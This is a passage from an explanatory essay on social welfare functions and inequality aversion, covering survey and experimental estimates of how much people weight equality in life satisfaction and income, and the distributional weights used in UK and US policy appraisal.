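Sen accepts that his view can conflict with the Pareto principle. In *The Standard of Living* he agrees that an outcome is better if it has more of one valuable thing and no less of any other, but denies that utilities are the only valuable things. His position is most convincing when Ana prefers entertainment because she has stopped hoping to go out. If she is well informed and simply likes the entertainment more, buying her the wheelchair looks like paternalism. Capabilities partly avoid this difficulty because they concern what people are able to do rather than what they choose. If Ana received enough money to buy either, she would have the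 capability to go out whichever she bought.

### Measuring opportunities

One can also keep the mathematics of inequality aversion and change what goes into it. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, build a function that is averse to unequal opportunity. They sort people into groups by circumstances outside their control, such as their parents' income, and treat the spread of incomes within each group as the prospect that its members faced. The planner works out each group's expected utility U from income and then calculates

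W = −(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θU)),

where larger groups count for more in the average and θ is the degree of aversion to unequal opportunity. This is the equivalent from the exponential family, with groups in place of people, so the limit θ = 0 is the utilitarian case and a very high θ counts almost only the worst-off group.

Suppose half of all children have poor parents, and half of all children will earn $20,000 and the other half $80,000. In one society, the children of poor parents get all the low incomes. In the other, every child has an even chance of either income. The table expresses W as the income that would be equally good if everyone had it, taking utility to be the logarithm of income, as Wienand and colleagues do in their applications.

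| θ | Parents determine income | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | $32,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $27,400 | $40,000 |
| towards infinity | $20,000 | $40,000 |

An impartial function of final incomes would rank the two societies as equal, because their incomes are the same apart from who gets them.

Wienand and colleagues apply the function to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s. A 10 per cent difference in parents' income was associated with a difference in children's income of about 2 per cent for the 1940s cohort and about 4.4 per cent for the 1980s cohort. The 1940s cohort ranks highest and the 1980s cohort lowest at every θ, but the 1960s cohort ranks above the 1950s cohort at low values of θ and below it at high ones. Sampling error makes this order less certain than it appears. Among the 50 largest local labour markets, only Boston, Jacksonville and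 New Orleans keep the same rank for every θ from 0 to 2, and none does across all values of θ.

With the groups fixed, raising anyone's income raises W at any finite θ, so the function satisfies the Pareto principle as long as people care only about their own incomes. Like the extra weight on Ana's utility, it favours people because of a fact about them that the policy doesn't change. It also avoids the problem of adaptation, because the planner's utility curve applies to income, not to how satisfied people say they are.

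But income is still not capability, and this function, like other functions of income, leaves out what Ana has to spend on care. Sorting people by disability would show that disabled people earn less, but not that they need more. An index of capabilities could replace income in the formula, though someone would first have to decide how much being able to move about matters compared with being well nourished. Sen expected such weights to depend partly on social conventions, and so to differ between societies.

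## How much inequality aversion do people show, and what do governments assume?

Anyone who uses one of these functions has to choose a degree of inequality aversion, whether the inputs are utilities, opportunities or capabilities. Some economists have asked the public what it should be. Most asked about incomes, but people may favour equal incomes just because money does more for the poor. Newer surveys ask about welfare itself, so they bear more directly on Sen's dispute with the utilitarians.

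### Helping people at different levels of life satisfaction

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, report an August 2025 survey of 2,068 UK adults. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and learned how the rest of the population answers. They then judged how important it is to raise another person's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. Layard and Oparina set the importance of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated each higher step by moving a dial between 0 and 100. The survey excluded steps below 2 because only about 1 per cent of people report such low satisfaction.

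| Starting level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance of a one-point rise | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Power family, α = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |
| Exponential family, κ = 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 50 |

The median respondent thought a rise from 9 to 10 was about half as important as a rise from 2 to 3. Weights in the power family are proportional to u^(−α), so plotting the log of the weight against the log of u gives a straight line with slope −α. Layard and Oparina fitted such a line to the answers and estimated α at 0.48, which is close to measuring social welfare by the sum of the square roots of u.

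At that value, (1, 9) is as good as Ana and Ben having 4.04 each, so it almost ties with (4, 4). The comparison relies on a guess about the step from 1 to 2, which the survey didn't cover. Moving from (1, 9) to (4, 4) takes five points from Ben, and the median weights on those points add up to 331. The weights on Ana's steps from 2 to 4 add up to 183, so the two profiles tie if her step from 1 to 2 has a weight of 148. The power function gives that step a weight of about 139.

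Layard and Oparina give an example in which the weights change a decision. One policy raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces a larger total gain, but with the median weights the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

The estimate depends heavily on how well respondents understood the task. About 21 per cent said that the questions made no sense at all, and their answers give an α of −0.10. The 27 per cent who said that the questions made complete sense have an α of 0.61, which makes (1, 9) equivalent to 3.8 each and therefore worse than (4, 4). People who struggled tended to give every step the same importance, so Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. They are probably right, but the survey can't distinguish confused respondents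 from convinced utilitarians, who would also give every step the same importance and might well say that the questions made no sense.

People who rated their own lives at 10 had an α of 0.14, compared with about 0.5 for those at 7 or below. Respondents under 35 were more averse to inequality than those over 55 (0.55 against 0.36), and men more than women (0.49 against 0.38). Those with household incomes above £60,000 had an α of 0.54, against 0.44 for those below £20,000. In studies of income inequality, by contrast, richer people are usually less averse. Better-educated respondents found the questions clearer, so some of the difference between income groups may come from how well they understood the questions.

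An α of 0.48 also assumes that 0 on the life satisfaction scale is the right zero point for measuring wellbeing. If the right zero point were 10 points lower, the same fall in importance from 100 to 49 would imply an α of about 1.6. The exponential family doesn't depend on where zero is, and with κ = 0.1 it fits the median answers about as well. Under it, (1, 9) is as good as 4.2 each, so the near-tie doesn't depend much on the choice of family.

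### Choosing a policy without knowing who will lose

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles instead. They described five lives to 300 UK adults, from a person who loves their job, family and sport to one who is too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

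In a medical setting, participants could keep one of these lives for certain or risk a worse one for the chance of a better one. They also chose between a policy that gave everybody the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. The instructions said that the policy would affect participants too, but not how. The chance of the worse outcome began at 1 in 2. If a participant refused, it fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

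In the choices without a risk of death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to risk in their own lives and 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society. Cooper and colleagues report that 73 per cent were more averse to inequality than to their own risk, but they label this figure "greater than or equal" in their results, so it may include people who were equally averse to both. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.62.

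Harsanyi's impartial observer treats an unequal society as a gamble over whose life to lead, and so should be equally cautious in both kinds of choice. Most participants were not equally cautious, even though they might have been among the losers. This is evidence against the observer as a description of how people judge policies, but Harsanyi meant it as an account of how they should judge them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be careful with other people's lives because they don't know what others would want.

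Attitudes to inequality had no detectable link with politics. Their correlation with a left–right scale based on five survey questions was −0.05, and supporters of different parties did not differ significantly. The sample of about 270 usable answers was large enough to rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Cooper and colleagues think that questions about life satisfaction may not evoke the political loyalties that questions about money do.

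They also calculated the equally distributed equivalent, which they call representative life satisfaction. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but the median participant's policy choices imply that the actual distribution was only as good as everyone having 5.69. This participant would therefore give up nearly a quarter of the average for equality. Square roots imply a much smaller sacrifice. Layard and Oparina's respondents rated their own lives 6.2 on average, which square roots reduce to an equivalent of about 5.8.

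### Why the two surveys disagree

Layard and Oparina compare the results by setting the value of raising someone from 2 to 4 at 100. In their own survey, raising someone from 8 to 10 is then worth 54. In the gambles it is worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how the participants' answers are combined. In the power family, that range corresponds to an α between roughly 1.8 and 3.5. At 3.5, (1, 9) is only as good as both people being at 1.3.

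Suppose everyone has a life satisfaction of 4, and a policy would raise it to 6 for four-fifths of people and lower it to 2 for the rest. By Layard and Oparina's median weights, each rise counts 152 and each fall 183, so the weighted gains are more than three times the weighted losses. But the median participant in the gambles refused this policy, and accepted it only when the share of losers fell to a tenth.

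One likely reason is that the policy in the gambles harms people, whereas Layard and Oparina asked only about helping them. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. A social welfare function doesn't distinguish between the two, so reluctance to cause harm looks like extra inequality aversion. Vivid descriptions of unhappy lives don't seem to be the reason, because participants who chose between numbers on the life satisfaction scale instead gave answers that were not systematically different.

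Cooper and colleagues' estimates also depend on how they turned choices into numbers. They assigned each participant the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the lowest chance of loss that the participant refused and the highest that they accepted. Someone who refuses a 1 in 2 chance and accepts 1 in 5 is recorded as indifferent at about 32 per cent, which implies that a loss counts 2.2 times as much as an equal gain. A person with Layard and Oparina's median weights would make the same choices and be given the same value, although for that person a loss counts only about 1.2 times as much.

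The method then multiplies these ratios together. There are three comparisons between the step from 2 to 4 and the step from 8 to 10, so a ratio of 2.2 in each makes the higher step worth about 10, although its true value to the person is 54. At a ratio of 4, the median across the gambles without death, the higher step is worth less than 2. This makes the estimates of how averse people are to inequality unreliable. It doesn't affect the finding that 87 per cent of people are averse, because anyone who refuses even odds is averse to some degree.

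People also tend to give very small probabilities too much weight. A participant who treats a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome as if it were one in five hundred will look extraordinarily cautious. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for a typical bias, the gap between average life satisfaction and its equally distributed equivalent shrank from at most 1.8 points to between 0.3 and 0.7. They warn that the correction is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured the bias for probabilities below 1 in 100. Disagreement about the weights also remains large after the correction, since the figure of 13 for a rise from 8 to 10 already includes such a correction.

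Layard and Oparina's survey has the opposite weakness, because confused answers pull α towards zero. They also assume that each point on the scale is an equally large improvement, and support this with evidence that people who answer twice are about equally consistent at every level. Cooper and colleagues object that people can use a scale evenly without valuing each step equally. If respondents thought that going from 9 to 10 was a smaller improvement than going from 2 to 3, the 49 would not show a concern for equality. Greene and Baron's experiments with utility ratings raised the same doubt.

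The gambles probably overstate α, and the dial probably understates it for people who take the question as intended. Even so, most people in both surveys do not simply add up life satisfaction.

### Transfers of income and whole societies

Studies of income inequality also give very different answers depending on the method. Some ask whether respondents approve of taking money from a richer person and giving a different amount to a poorer one, as in Okun's leaky bucket. Others ask respondents to choose between two imaginary societies, one with a higher average income and one with less inequality. Layard and Oparina summarise the usual results, which the table converts into the share of a small transfer that may be lost when the giver has twice the recipient's income.

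| Method | Usual estimates of ε | Acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a transfer | 0.1 to 0.5 | 7 to 29 per cent |
| Choosing between societies | 1 to over 3 | 50 to over 87 per cent |

Pirttilä and Uusitalo reported both kinds of estimate in the same 2010 study, so differences between the people surveyed are unlikely to explain the gap.

Reluctance to impose losses may explain part of the difference, as it may for life satisfaction. Transfer questions involve taking something from a richer person, so respondents who are reluctant to do so will approve fewer transfers and seem less averse to inequality. The policy gambles started from equality, so the same reluctance made participants seem more averse. Nobody loses anything in a choice between two societies, but respondents may imagine living in one of them, and their answers then partly reflect their caution about ending up poor.

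None of these questions affected anyone's income. In *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, Gehrke and González Amador (2026) gave 246 parents in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, a choice with real consequences. Each parent divided nine tokens between two of their own children, and the tokens determined how many of the 15 sessions of a course on artificial intelligence each child could attend. Parents learned that one child had done better on a test but not which one, so they couldn't favour a particular child.

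Each parent made the choice in six scenarios, and the researchers carried out one of them. A token bought more sessions for the stronger child in some scenarios than in others, so the number of sessions a parent had to give up for equality varied.

- 12.6 per cent of parents followed maximin, sometimes giving up nearly 90 per cent of the sessions that their children could have had.
- 10.6 per cent chose the highest total. When several divisions gave the same total, these parents often chose the most equal one, which is the tie-breaker open to a utilitarian who follows Sidgwick.
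- 76.8 per cent fell in between. Their median α was 0.5.

The middle half of the in-between group had values of α from about 0.2 to 2.1. This is a wide range, since (1, 9) is as good as 4.6 each at the lower value and 1.7 each at the higher. The agreement with the UK figure of 0.48 may be a coincidence, because dividing course sessions between one's own children is different from dividing life satisfaction between strangers. When the payoff from concentrating tokens on one child rose, parents on average moved tokens towards the stronger child, although those who followed maximin did not. Two parents with the same attitude to inequality may therefore divide resources very differently if they face different payoffs.

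### One number, two explanations

The parents' choices alone could not show why they favoured equality. Suppose one mother thinks every session is worth the same and has an α of 0.5. Another thinks each extra session adds less, so that a child's benefit is the square root of the number of sessions, and she adds up the children's benefits, which means her α is 0. Both consider one session for one child and nine for the other as good as four each, and they will make the same choice in every scenario.

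Economists call this an identification problem, because the data fit several explanations equally well. Gehrke and González Amador point out that the choices depend only on the product of two numbers, one for the parent's attitude to inequality and one for how quickly the value of extra sessions falls. To separate the two numbers, they asked parents how much they would pay for one more session after a child had already attended various numbers of sessions. They had also told parents that every session was self-contained and taught the same amount. Their division of parents into three types still holds if they assume all sessions are equally valuable.

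Income raises the same problem. Suppose a judge weights a person's utility by u^(−α), and let η be the rate at which the marginal utility of income falls, so that a 1 per cent rise in income lowers marginal utility by η per cent. Let s be the percentage by which the same rise in income raises total utility. The weight on an extra pound for this person is

u^(−α) × marginal utility.

When income rises by 1 per cent, the first factor falls by αs per cent and the second by η per cent. The weight therefore falls by their sum, which gives

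ε = η + αs.

A survey of attitudes to income inequality estimates only ε, so estimating α requires separate evidence about η. It also requires specifying the zero of utility, because s depends on it.

Estimates of η are mostly between 1 and 1.5, so by the formula a utilitarian should have an ε of at least 1. People whose answers to transfer questions imply an ε of 0.1 to 0.5 therefore give the poor less priority than the utilitarian whom Sen accused of ignoring distribution. Taken literally, their answers imply a negative α, which would mean that welfare should go to those who already have the most of it, and hardly anyone believes that. More likely, respondents underestimate how much more money matters to poor people, or they think the richer person has some right to keep it. In either case, economists can't infer a social welfare function from their answers.

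### The British weights

Governments need a value of ε when they compare policies that affect rich and poor people differently. The United Kingdom's official guide to appraising policies, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), tells analysts how to weight the benefits and costs for a particular group:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust incomes for the number of adults and children in each household. A pound then counts as £2.46 for a group at half the national median and as 41 pence for a group at twice the median. With these weights, taking £1,000 from a household in the richer group to give to one in the poorer group would be worthwhile even if only £170 arrived. Under the World Bank's Prosperity Gap, which uses an ε of 2, the transfer would be worthwhile even if less arrived.

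Analysts may choose whether to apply the weights, but must show unweighted figures beside any weighted ones. The Treasury justifies the weights by saying that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a low-income household than to a high-income one. It describes 1.3 as an estimate of how quickly the marginal utility of income falls, based on international evidence. This is η in the formula above, and the Treasury adds nothing for α.

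The Treasury uses a different value of η when it compares costs and benefits at different dates. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets η at 1.0 for consumption, citing estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. With η at 1.0, a pound for the group at half the median would count as £2 instead of £2.46. A utilitarian would want a reason for thinking that the value of an extra pound falls faster with income when comparing people alive today than when comparing generations.

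Under the Treasury's guidance, analysts can also value policies by their effect on life satisfaction, using a standard price for raising one person's satisfaction by one point for a year. Layard and Oparina note that such appraisals usually count a point the same whoever receives it. The British approach is therefore utilitarian in both cases, because it gives less weight to a rich person's pound only on the grounds that it does them less good, and it weights every point of life satisfaction equally. A planner who accepted an α of 0.48 would have to change how life satisfaction is treated far more than how income is weighted. If a 10 per cent rise in income raised someone's life satisfaction by 1 per cent, s would be 0.1, and ε would rise only from 1.3 to about 1.35.

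Like other functions of income, the formula leaves out what Ana has to spend on care, so she gets the same weight as a healthy neighbour with the same income and household.

### The American weights and their repeal

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on weighing their costs and benefits. The new version allowed agencies to weight people's gains and losses with the same kind of formula as the British one, with an exponent of 1.4. A dollar would count as $2.64 for a group at half the median income and as 38 cents for a group at twice the median. The justification was again that the marginal utility of income falls as income rises.

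*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that these weights assume a plain sum of identical utility functions. Its practical objection concerns regulations that save lives. Agencies value a lower risk of death by what people will pay for it, and richer people pay more. The article argues that, on current evidence, the weights do not exactly offset this difference, so people's safety does not count equally. The two would cancel if willingness to pay rose with income at the same rate as the weight fell. If willingness to pay were instead proportional to income, then with an exponent of 1.4, protecting someone at half the median income would count 1.32 times as much as protecting someone at the median, and protecting someone at twice the median would count 0.76 times as much.

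The article calls such results inequities in protection. A prioritarian might welcome extra weight on the safety of poorer people, but would have to defend it as a moral view, because the weights are supposed to correct only for differences in what a dollar is worth to people. Here they would also make saving some lives count for more than saving others.

Agencies had little time to use the new version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024 and to other final regulations from January 2025. President Trump then directed the budget office to revoke it and restore the September 2003 version, in an executive order (Federal Register, 2025). A White House list of memoranda dates the change to 12 February 2025. The order's stated aim was to cut the cost of regulation, and it required agencies to identify ten existing regulations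 for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. It did not discuss distributional weights.

American agencies have therefore returned to adding up dollars without weights. This ranks policies as if ε were 0, so a dollar lost by a poor family cancels a dollar gained by a rich one, although supporters call the approach neutral about distribution. Some economists defend it because they think that regulators are badly placed to redistribute income and that elected politicians should do it through taxes and benefits.

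*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) argues that analysts should use weights to correct for the falling value of money as people get richer, but not to reflect concern about how welfare is distributed. One attraction of this division is that η is a question of fact on which evidence can improve, while α is a moral judgement that analysts have no special authority to make. But leaving α out of the weights means setting it to zero, which is the utilitarian's moral judgement. Officials could avoid that only by considering the distribution of welfare separately when making decisions.

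The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) continued to argue for weights after the repeal, to avoid bias against people with low incomes. It explains how to calculate them from income brackets or individual household records, and how to allow for taxes, benefits and household size. The choice of data matters because a single weight for a whole group hides the differences within it. Suppose a group has three members, whose incomes are half the national median, the median and twice the median. The group's median equals the national one, so the British formula gives every pound the group receives a weight of 1. If each person gets their own weight, the average is 1.29, so a policy that gives all three the same amount is worth 29 per cent more than it is under the single weight.
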